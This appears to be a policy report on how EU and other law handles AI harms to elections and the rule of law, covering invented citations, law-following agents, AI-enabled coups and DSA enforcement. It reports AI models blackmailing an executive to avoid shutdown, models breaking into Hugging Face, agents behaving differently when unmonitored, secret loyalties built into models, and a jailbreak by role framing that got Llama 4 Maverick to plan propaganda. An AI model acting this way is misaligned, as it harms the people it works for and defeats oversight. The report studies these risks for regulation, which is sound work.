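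New cases seem to be getting rarer. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there weren't that many cases, "all things considered". The decline may shrink as recent decisions reach the database. Lawyers are also not clearly improving, since Vaquill counted 361 American entries involving them by mid-October 2026, compared with 207 in all of 2025.

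With a few exceptions, the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it mostly records errors that courts caught. Errors that courts missed could do more damage, because later judges might rely on them, and nobody knows how many there are.

Errors by officials are more worrying than errors by litigants, because officials exercise the state's power. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently after a web search returned an AI answer, according to a Guardian report that guestposter quotes in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with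 AI tools. Barrister Matthew Lee's broader British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

In one of the Bureau's cases, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place but condemned the method. The case involved no invented law, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the problem and might have written a more effective statement. The defendant's protection depended on someone finding out how the officer had produced the document.

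Judges make these mistakes too. In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi, Henry Wingate, blocked a state law on diversity programmes. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases it did not contain, and cited statements from four people who may not exist. He replaced the order with a backdated correction, which still cited a nonexistent case, and called the errors "clerical". He later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft that skipped the usual review. In October 2026 an appeals court lifted a later injunction and reassigned the case to another judge, but imposed no sanction (Robinson, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, 2026). A bill in New York would subject judges to discipline if they use AI recklessly in their decisions (Queens Daily Eagle,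 *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, 2026).

Judges' use of AI is now common. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so at least weekly, mostly for legal research. About a quarter had no official policy on AI in their chambers, and 45.5% said court administrators had offered them no training. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true share of users could be lower.

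A duty to stop models inventing law would have nearly all the same parts as the limit on mercury. The protected interest is a litigant's right to a decision based on law that exists, and courts have documented many times how invented law leads to harm. A provider could measure the problem by asking its model a thousand questions across different areas of law and checking every citation against court records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this kind of check, built by Free Law Project, an American non-profit. Someone would still have to choose a threshold, such as one invented case per thousand answers.

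The provider could then try to meet the threshold by training the model to admit when it has found nothing, or by connecting it to a legal database. A database helps but doesn't eliminate hallucinations. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that legal research tools with such a connection still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although those tools ran on older models.

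Invented precedents are the easiest rule-of-law harm to measure, but Article 55 probably does not cover them except on the broad reading. As with wrong polling dates, the obstacle is that the error takes no advanced ability and the newest models seem to make it less often.

Other parts of the Act fill only some of this gap. They treat the administration of justice as a high-risk use of AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Those rules also depend on a system's intended use, so they would be poorly suited to cases where a clerk or police officer uses an ordinary chatbot.

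### Models that break the law

Some models now act as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer, such as writing software or negotiating a purchase, with little supervision. Suppose a debt collector asks an agent to find out whether a customer can pay. The agent comes across the customer's old password in a file, logs in to her email and reads her bank statements. If an employee did this, it would be a crime. In a real case in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

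The Code calls this propensity "lawlessness" and explains it as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. This wording lets a tester ask what the law would have required of a human employee, without deciding whether a model can have duties or intentions of its own. The Code treats lawlessness as a source of risk, but no commitment requires a provider to reduce it below a set level.

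In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law go further by requiring AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would serve its principal, the person or body it works for, but refuse to break the law on the principal's behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that programmers no longer need to translate a few rules into code, as earlier scholars mostly imagined, because models can read statutes and case law, and could consult a lawyer in hard cases.

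They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal only to its principal and would obey the law only when breaking it might get the principal into trouble. One of their examples is an AI prison warden that forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a disrespectful prisoner, permanently damaging his eyesight. If a human warden did this, the prisoner could sue him under American civil rights law. He could not sue the AI warden, because it is not a legal person, or the medical staff, because the AI deceived them. In some states he could not sue the state either, which would leave him without a remedy.

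Liability after the fact is weaker against governments, so O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent violations through design. More than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. They disagreed about whether lawsuits and insurance could restrain private companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

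The workshop also produced several objections:

- People tolerate many laws partly because enforcement is patchy. An agent that never broke a minor rule could make laws bite in ways that legislators never intended.
- Someone has to decide how the agent interprets the law, for instance whether it follows the literal text or the purpose. A provider that makes this choice for millions of agents has an influence on the law that no single judge has.
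- An agent that learns who tends to commit crimes might refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

These are serious objections to a duty to obey all laws at all times, but they are much weaker against a duty to avoid a short list of clear offences, such as breaking into computers, forging documents, threatening people and bribing officials. Few people want the laws against these offences enforced only some of the time, and lawyers seldom disagree about the central cases.

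Other critics think existing law may not restrict AI enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of agents could learn to get around rules against market manipulation that lawmakers wrote for human traders. Many offences also require intent, which is hard to apply to a model.

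Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal argument but questions whether it is technically possible for developers to build in lasting obedience to the law. An agent might comply during tests and stop when it is not being monitored. Knowing the law does not ensure that a model will obey it. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had managed no better than a B in 2022, but these exams measure only whether a model can identify an offence.

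Tests of conduct are rarer, and the best known covers only a few kinds of wrongdoing. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a simulated company. In one scenario, a model learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in most of theirs. The experiment shows that a provider can test for lawless conduct, but the percentages don't show how agents behave in ordinary offices today, because Anthropic deliberately left the models few other options and developers have since replaced all of these models.

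A broader test could give an agent 500 realistic tasks in which the quickest solution is a crime, and count how often it commits the crime. The AI Office could repeat the test with its own tasks, which the provider had never seen. Regulators would still have to set a threshold. Even at a rate of one offence in 10,000 tasks, an agent that performs ten million tasks a day would commit a thousand offences daily. Regulators would probably need different limits for a parking violation and a forged court document.

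Lawlessness also fits the definition of systemic risk much better than invented citations do. Only recent models can work alone for hours and break into a well-defended computer system in the process, so the risk is plausibly specific to high-impact capabilities even if the definition is read narrowly.

### When nobody is left to refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within days. People who want to rule unlawfully usually need soldiers, police officers and administrators to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.

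Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside a company or government could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would then behave normally in thousands of offices until the person it was loyal to needed it. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons far better than its opponents could. The group might be the leaders of an AI company, so the danger does not come only from governments.

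*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) gives modest experimental support to the idea that machines refuse less often than people. People and language models reported die rolls on behalf of someone who would earn more from higher numbers. When instructed to cheat outright, the models complied much more often than the people did. The stakes were small, and providers can train a model to refuse, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model would do if a general asked it to help arrest members of a parliament.

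Davidson and colleagues propose that developers adopt rules forbidding models to assist with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and strong security against tampering, including by the company's own staff. They also want developers to be open about what their models can do and to share powerful capabilities with several institutions, so that no single group has them alone. They think governments should avoid relying on AI systems that answer to one person.

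One objection to this scenario is that AI would have to replace a large part of the state before human refusal stopped mattering. A government that needs people to guard buildings and drive tanks still depends on their consent. That makes the danger less immediate, but it is a poor reason to wait, since officials who have already lost their jobs can't refuse anything. The objection also applies less to secret loyalties, which could matter while humans still hold most posts.

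A better reply is that a law-abiding agent might help leaders at every step of dismantling a democracy, because they often do it with decrees, emergency powers and friendly judges. Constitutional limits would stop some of these steps, but the agent would have to decide which court or ministry to believe when they disagree. The remedies can also conflict, since sharing capabilities widely makes a coup harder but a cyberattack easier. Strict design rules for private companies may favour the largest developers, as some critics mentioned in Lawfare's report fear, and so concentrate power in another way.

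Secret loyalties are an unusually good subject for a rule that a regulator can check. The threshold can be zero, since there is no legitimate reason for a model sold to the public to serve one person in secret. A provider can require two people to approve every change to a model's training, keep records of those changes and let outsiders examine them. An inspector can check all of this without estimating the probability of an AI-enabled coup, which nobody can do from past cases because there haven't been any. An audit of the finished model is less dependable, because a well-hidden loyalty might not show up in tests.

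Open loyalty is a harder case because an official's assistant is supposed to follow the official's instructions, so the rule has to specify which ones to refuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that governments should not entrust power to AI agents until someone has verified that they will obey the law "even when instructed not to". A provider could test this before a sale for clear cases, such as an order to ignore an election result. In doubtful cases, the agent could stop until a named official signed the order, so that a person who can be sued or prosecuted would again be responsible.

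### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has raised the question of who may limit a government's use of a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

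Each side has won in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

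These rulings concern free speech and the security of military suppliers. Neither settles who should decide how much surveillance is too much.

The government has a good argument that a company should not decide which government uses of its model to block. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a programme's budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's executives. If a state had to ask a supplier for permission during a crisis, it would have given up part of its authority. The technical control that would let a provider block unlawful surveillance could also let the provider, or someone who had infiltrated it, disable a lawful operation.

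In Anthropic's favor, existing surveillance law assumes that human analysts are scarce. Officers may be allowed to read one person's public posts, buy some location data and look at a camera recording, but a model could do the same for everyone in the country at once. Until the legislature has considered this, "any lawful use" may permit many uses that no legislature chose to allow. A company is also normally free to decide what it sells and on what terms.

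A model that refuses a clearly illegal order enforces a limit set by the legislature, and the courts can correct it if it misreads the law, whereas a model that refuses a lawful order enforces its provider's own policy. Anthropic's conditions were partly its own policy, because some uses of autonomous weapons and some large-scale surveillance may well be legal. Under the rule of law, the legislature should set such limits after public debate, and the courts should apply them. In the meantime, a provider can reasonably set its own limits if it states them openly in the contract, so that the government can accept them or buy elsewhere, but it should not build in a hidden means of overriding the customer.

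Refusals of the first kind also need protection from the government. If a state can punish a provider for asking for limits, every provider has a commercial reason to sell a model that never refuses, even when an order is illegal. European law would not fully prevent this, because the AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where governments are likely to be most tempted to demand such a model.

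## Can the harm be traced to the model, or does it lie with products, platforms and users?

Suppose the queues at the Mill Street polling station are two hours long. A resident who tells her neighbour this is being helpful, but a firm that sends the same message to 40,000 supporters of one party, from accounts that seem to belong to local people, is trying to discourage them from voting. The message is true in both cases, and a language model would write it equally well for either sender.

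The best argument against placing the duty on the model's provider is that the provider often lacks the information to tell campaigning from manipulation. The difference depends on who sends a text, to whom and how often, but the provider may see only a request for a short message about queues. If another company's product sits between the model and the user, the provider may not know who the user is. If the user has downloaded the model's weights (its parameters) and runs the model on their own computers, the provider cannot see the requests.

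Some harms have no wrongdoer. If ten parties and forty interest groups each used a model to send voters one friendly, accurate text message a day in the last week of a campaign, no sender would break any rule. But people who got fifty messages a day would stop reading them, including the one from the electoral commission about a polling station that had moved.

### The drafters' reason for looking elsewhere

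The Code's drafters relied on a version of this argument in their third draft, which included "risk to democratic processes" in its list of optional risks (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*). CDT quotes their justification that these risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the thinking was that people use general-purpose models in many ways that developers don't directly know about, so the companies that build products on the models should be responsible for applications that infringe human rights.

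CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, whose signatories include Article 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, replied that the Act requires model providers to assess all systemic risks, whether or not someone else must assess them too. This reading of the law is convincing, because Article 55 contains no exception for risks that another law also addresses. The drafters would still have a reasonable policy argument if the other laws dealt with those risks adequately, because a second assessment by the model's provider would then add little except cost.

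### How much the other laws cover

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Partnership for Democracy thinks the ban could arguably cover systems that analyse voter data for personalised political targeting. But it considers the requirements very strict, especially those on significant harm and a direct causal link between system and harm, and it found little help in the Commission's guidelines. If a chatbot tricked a voter into staying at home, it would be hard to persuade a court that losing one vote was significant harm to her, and harder still to show that many such cases changed a result.

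Point 8(b) of Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Their makers must assess and manage risks before selling them. The postponed rules for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. France is due to elect a president before then.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, set two conditions for classifying an election-related system as high-risk. The maker must intend the system to affect voters' choices or turnout, and voters must be directly exposed to its output. It does not matter whether the system succeeds or who uses it. The Commission's examples include chatbots designed to win voters over to a candidate, systems that target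 political adverts, and tools that recommend a party based on a voter's views.

The European Partnership for Democracy had criticised the requirement of intent, but in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) it welcomes a much broader scope than it had foreseen. Under the draft, a general-purpose chatbot stays outside the high-risk category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts. The organisation infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting-advice tool, but it finds the point "somewhat buried" and wants the Commission to specify which safeguards are enough. The law firm Hogan Lovells likewise concludes that general-purpose systems may become high-risk unless their documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses.

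On that reading, the chatbots that kept recommending the same two parties to Dutch voters would probably have been high-risk systems. The Code's drafters therefore have a decent case on slanted voting advice, at least from December 2027. The rule applies to the product that gives the advice, and the product's maker can change its instructions without retraining the model.

The category offers much less protection against other dangers. The European Commission excludes tools that only write campaign material for a party to review and deliver, although writing is the part of a campaign to which a model contributes most. It also excludes chatbots that give neutral information for election authorities. Because classification depends on purpose, such a chatbot remains excluded even if it gives the wrong polling date. The category also deliberately excludes covert interference. The Commission explains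 that the high-risk rules concern legitimate political influence, and it leaves election manipulation to the DSA, the political advertising rules and its European Democracy Shield, a set of policy plans.

CDT found a further gap in the rules for high-risk products. Makers of these products must manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through product design or by providing technical information. If a risk comes from the underlying model, redesigning the product will probably not remove it. The drafters of the Code would thus have passed the risk to product makers who may have no duty to manage it.

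The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Kovalchuk (2026) sets out the main ones in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, and must mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. Anyone who uses an AI system to publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must generally disclose the use of AI. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so a political party whose staff read every text post before publishing it under the party's name does not have to label those posts.

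Worldwide, Anthropic now puts an invisible watermark in text from Claude models released after that date. According to Kovalchuk, the company acknowledges that a missing watermark doesn't prove a person wrote the text, and taking a screenshot or changing the file format can erase the record of where content came from. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model wrote the message about Mill Street, not who paid for it or how many other people received it.

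**Political advertising.** EU Regulation 2024/900 requires political adverts to carry a label and the sponsor's name, and it restricts the use of personal data to target them. Its duties fall on sponsors, advertising firms and publishers, who are much better placed than a model's provider to know who is paying and who will see the advert. This is the drafters' strongest example for open campaigns, but it is weak for covert ones, because a firm that poses as 300 local residents will not name its sponsor, and the platform may not realise that the posts are advertising.

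The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms assess risks to civic discourse and elections, and Hacker and colleagues note that its scope partly overlaps with the Code's entry on harmful manipulation. But as CDT points out, the duty applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model provider has this duty only if it also runs such a service. Recital 118 of the AI Act allows for systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. These might arise in a private conversation in a political party's own app, or in a local forum with 20,000 members.

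CDT expects even less from the other two laws the drafters named. Regulators still decide case by case how the EU's data protection law applies to models, and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online companies, requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

Together, these laws deal fairly well with open political advertising and, eventually, with products built to influence voters. But none of them requires anyone to find out before release how persuasive a model is, or how often it gives wrong voting information across all the products that contain it.

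### What a provider can see and change

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of risk that the Code also distinguishes. Capabilities are what a model can do, propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances are what its setting makes possible, including the interface and the users. A provider can test capabilities and propensities directly but controls affordances only in part.

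Before release, a provider can measure how far its model shifts opinions and partly change this through further training. It can set the model's default behaviour, such as whether it names a party when someone asks how to vote, or whether it sends people to the electoral commission's website for deadlines. It can also build in a watermark and train the model to refuse some requests. Such corrections carry over into most products built on the model, whereas a product maker can correct only its own products.

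A provider that runs the model on its own computers can also vet its customers and monitor how they use it, which may reveal one customer asking for the same argument in the voices of 300 different people.

The provider can't see where the text goes, who reads it, or how it combines with messages from other senders. It can rarely infer a user's intent from a single request, but often can from a month of requests from the same account. However, a company that reads its users' conversations to judge their political motives also endangers them, especially dissidents and journalists. The Code's suggested methods include privacy-preserving logging, which reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

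### What existing tests measure

Providers can influence their models' capabilities and propensities. To see how existing tests cover these, Prandi and colleagues examined six well-known benchmarks containing 194,955 questions in total. Five of the six appear in major developers' public documents. The team used a language model to sort each question by the capabilities and propensities in the Code, after comparing its classifications with those of human experts on 597 questions.

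Only 642 questions, about one in 300, concerned a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Another 1,353 concerned lawlessness, and none concerned evading human oversight. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% tested reliability.

Prandi and colleagues' figure for harmful manipulation can be misleading. When they grouped the questions under the Code's four specified risks, harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, compared with 1.7% or less for each of the others. But about 94% of the questions in that group concern hallucination and bias, and most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. The study counted wrong answers to these as hallucinations, but a model's exam score doesn't show whether it can talk someone out of voting. The study also leaves out specialised safety tests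 and the private evaluations that companies commission, so it covers the standard public benchmarks of 2025 rather than everything developers do.

Newer tests measure the risk more directly. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks by the four specified risks and tested them on 18 models from nine developers. They also reworded each item and placed it in a realistic setting, with background documents and a role for the model. Manipulation was the lowest-scoring risk for seven of the nine developers, with scores from 31 to 60 out of 100 (higher is safer).

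In one example, the researchers asked Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to create an AI for spreading propaganda against feminist movements, and it refused. They then repeated the request while posing as consultants to a government, with invented meeting notes attached and instructions that cast the model as a propaganda system, and it offered a plan. The weights were identical in both cases, so the different responses support the claim that harm depends on context. The example also shows that a provider can test a range of contexts before release, since these researchers did so from outside the company.

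However, the scores mostly reflect how models respond to requests, and don't show whether anyone would believe the result. Manipulation was also the hardest risk to test by rewording. A human judge thought only two thirds of the reworded manipulation items still tested the same harm, compared with 83% across all four risks, although the sample was small. Emmerson and colleagues suggest that manipulation items are inherently difficult to reword without changing what they test.

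Experiments with people can fill part of this gap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends the tests that Google used for Gemini 3 Pro. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India, and some of the decisions had real stakes. The researchers separately measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed and how often the model used manipulative techniques, then checked whether the two were connected. Measuring them separately matters for a legal duty because a model that changes minds with good arguments should not be treated like one that does so by frightening people. The provider can run such tests without knowing who will use the model later.

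### One covert campaign, run in two ways

In this invented example, a firm working for a foreign government wants fewer people in one region to vote. It creates 300 fake residents who join neighbourhood groups and chat about roadworks and football for two months. In the last week before the vote, they start to complain about queues and lost ballots, and say that politicians are all the same. The table shows who could stop the firm at each step if it uses a model through the provider's interface, and if it downloads one.

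| Step | Provider's interface | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | The provider, by checking who its business customers are | The provider, but only by not publishing the weights |
| Inventing the residents and their posts | The provider, if the model refuses; a request for "characters in a novel" may get through | Nobody outside the firm, which can train the refusals away |
| Marking the text as AI-generated | The provider can add a watermark, which the firm may weaken by rewording | Nobody outside the firm, which can leave the mark out |
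| Two months of conversation | The provider, whose logs show one customer writing as 300 people | Nobody, unless a company that rents out the computers notices |
| Opening accounts and joining groups | The platform | The platform |
| Spreading the complaints | The platform and the groups' moderators | The platform and the groups' moderators |
| Paying for the campaign | Police or election authorities who trace the money | Police or election authorities who trace the money |

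The provider can intervene at four of the seven steps in the first version. In the second, it can intervene only once, before the firm has done anything. So the claim that providers can't see the harm is largely right for downloaded models, but much weaker for models they run themselves.

If a careful provider turns a firm away, the firm can still switch to a downloaded model, as the operation against the Japanese prime minister seems to have done. Kovalchuk concludes that the AI Act has almost no practical reach over someone who runs a modified model on private computers. The compute threshold makes this worse. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1, a powerful model with downloadable weights, would apparently fall below it, although the Commission could still designate such a model on other grounds. Someone who removes a model's refusals will not normally become its provider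 in law, because doing so takes far too little training to count as a significant modification.

This substitution limits what a duty on providers can achieve, but it doesn't make the duty pointless. Running a downloaded model well takes some skill and equipment, and without the best hosted models, a campaign's imitations of residents may be less convincing. It is uncertain how much less convincing they would be, given how persuasive a small Llama model became with modest additions.

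For a model with downloadable weights, nearly the whole duty has to apply before release. A provider should test the model with its refusals and watermark removed, as a hostile user would have it, and compare its persuasiveness with that of models anyone can already download. If it is no more persuasive, publishing it adds little to this risk. If it is clearly more persuasive, the provider can't rely on later monitoring and has to decide whether to publish at all. The provider should also weigh the democratic benefits of publication, since outside researchers can examine the model for political slant and a public authority can run it without depending on a foreign company.

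### Sharing the duty along the chain

The case suggests that each company's duties should cover what it can see and change. The model provider would test persuasion and accuracy, set default behaviour and monitor its own service. The product maker would be responsible for the product's instructions and for keeping its sources up to date. Platforms would look for coordinated accounts, and sponsors would identify themselves.

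Some existing proposals fit this division. The European Partnership for Democracy wants model providers to mark AI-generated political content, restrict features such as deepfakes and extreme personalisation around elections, and document their models' limitations for public authorities. In its comments on the draft high-risk guidelines, it proposes that tools for analysing voter data should count as high-risk when their results feed directly into efforts to influence voters, but not when they only inform researchers. This distinction is sensible because it depends on whether the results are used to reach voters rather than on the technique.

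The companies also have to share information. CDT criticised the third draft for leaving product makers to deal with risks to fundamental rights while requiring model providers to tell them very little about training data and testing, and nothing about the providers' measures for detecting bias. A small firm that builds a town's election assistant can't easily run a thousand test questions in three languages, but if the provider warned it that the model often gets postal voting deadlines wrong, it could, for instance, make the assistant quote the official page.

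Information should also flow from platforms to providers, as the example of the fake residents shows. The provider can see that one customer writes as 300 people, but it doesn't know where the posts appear and might assume the customer is a novelist. The platform can see 300 accounts, but it doesn't know that they share an author and might assume they belong to real residents. If the platform sent the provider a few suspicious posts, the provider could search its logs for them and confirm the link without handing over anyone else's conversations. The European Commission supervises both the largest platforms and the providers of general-purpose models, so it is well placed to set up such a channel and decide what the companies may share.

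No way of dividing duties among companies will deal with the fifty text messages a day, because each model wrote a few harmless sentences and each sender had a right to send them. If the messages are a problem, the remedy is an ordinary rule of election law, such as a limit on unsolicited campaign messages, which parliaments can pass without mentioning AI.

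## How have other laws handled the same problem?

The EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms to assess risks to elections since 2023. Their experience is the best evidence so far of how companies handle such a broad legal duty. A Council of Europe treaty on AI places a similar duty on states instead. California and New York require AI developers to guard against a short list of disasters, which does not include damage to democracy.

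### The DSA's open-ended duty

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess, among other systemic risks, any actual or foreseeable negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must do this at least once a year, and again before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. An independent auditor checks their compliance every year, they publish a version of the results, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

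The DSA's wording avoids the main dispute over the AI Act because it doesn't require a risk to be specific to the most advanced services. A platform can't ignore wrong polling dates just because smaller sites spread them too. But the DSA doesn't define civic discourse or set an acceptable level of remaining risk.

In March 2024, less than three months before the European Parliament elections, the Commission supplied some of the missing detail in guidelines on electoral risks. It advised platforms to set up a team for each election with people who know the country and its languages, show users official voting information, label political adverts and agree on emergency contacts with national authorities. After the vote, platforms should review what worked. The guidelines aren't binding, but a platform that doesn't follow them must be able to show that its own measures are just as effective.

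The guidelines advise providers of generative AI services to base answers about elections on reliable sources where possible, such as electoral authorities, and to warn users that the answers may contain errors. Providers should also make synthetic images and recordings detectable, have testers attack the system before release, and set metrics for the accuracy of its answers about elections. An official could check compliance with most of this advice. But the guidelines set no maximum error rate, so a company can follow the advice on metrics even if its chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong.

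The Commission applied this part of the DSA to a chatbot in May 2024, when it sent Microsoft a binding request for information about the AI features of its search engine Bing. It suspected that invented answers, deepfakes and automated manipulation could mislead voters. The Commission opened no formal proceedings before the European elections that June.

### What the platforms wrote, and what the Commission did

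Platforms published their first round of risk assessments in November 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of digital rights organisations, reviewed them in March 2025 and was disappointed. The companies wrote a lot about harmful posts by users and much less about risks from their own design, such as the systems that choose what people see. They gave little evidence that they had consulted the groups at risk, and little data to show that their safeguards worked. For instance, the number of false posts a platform removed doesn't show how many voters saw the ones it missed. The network campaigns for strict enforcement, so it was likely to be critical, but readers can check its complaint about missing data against the reports themselves.

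The hardest test came the same month, when Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 after campaigning largely on TikTok. According to Romanian intelligence documents, some 25,000 accounts became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December. Eleven days later the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok to examine whether it had properly assessed and reduced the risk of people manipulating its recommendations, and how it had handled political adverts and paid political content.

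That case was still open almost two years later, in October 2026, when the Commission was asking TikTok for further evidence and information, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Part of the delay may be because the facts are hard to establish. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the country's tax authority had traced one of the online campaigns that helped Georgescu to a payment by a rival party, the National Liberals, who said that others had diverted it. If investigators with access to bank records struggle to work out who ran a campaign, a platform could hardly have done it in two weeks. The DSA doesn't require platforms to do that, though, and the Commission only has to show that TikTok's assessment or safeguards were inadequate.

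The DSA's known penalties and formal accusations have mostly concerned matters other than elections. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Sîrbu (2026) reports in *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”* that EU regulators accused TikTok in November 2026 of breaking the DSA by leading users down a "rabbit hole" of videos. The stated concern was mental health, according to Capital's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă în UE*. So far, the duty does not seem to have led to any fines for neglecting risks to elections.

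A narrower rule in the same law, Article 38 of the DSA, produced a result within weeks. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one way of ranking posts that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram hid this option and kept switching people back to the profiled feed. On 2 October 2025, less than four weeks before the Dutch parliamentary election, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the user's choice permanent, with penalties of €100,000 a day. Meta appealed. The judge only had to check whether a setting stayed where the user had left it, which didn't require estimating the feed's effect on Dutch democracy.

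The comparison is slightly unfair because Article 34 covers election manipulation, a much bigger problem than a setting. It still suggests that a regulator who wants to see changes before polling day needs some rules about smaller matters, such as settings.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and mitigating risks to electoral processes, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

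People also use ChatGPT without searching the web, and the DSA may not cover those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. They add that the DSA might still cover ChatGPT's chat function, because Article 34 extends to the "related systems" of a designated service and the chat function could count as one.

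If ChatGPT looks up a polling date and cites an outdated page, OpenAI plainly has to consider that risk. If the model gives the same wrong date from memory, OpenAI could argue that it has no such duty because no search took place, even though a voter using the same window would not notice the difference. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment should extend beyond search results in any case, because training data and model design affect the quality of the information people receive.

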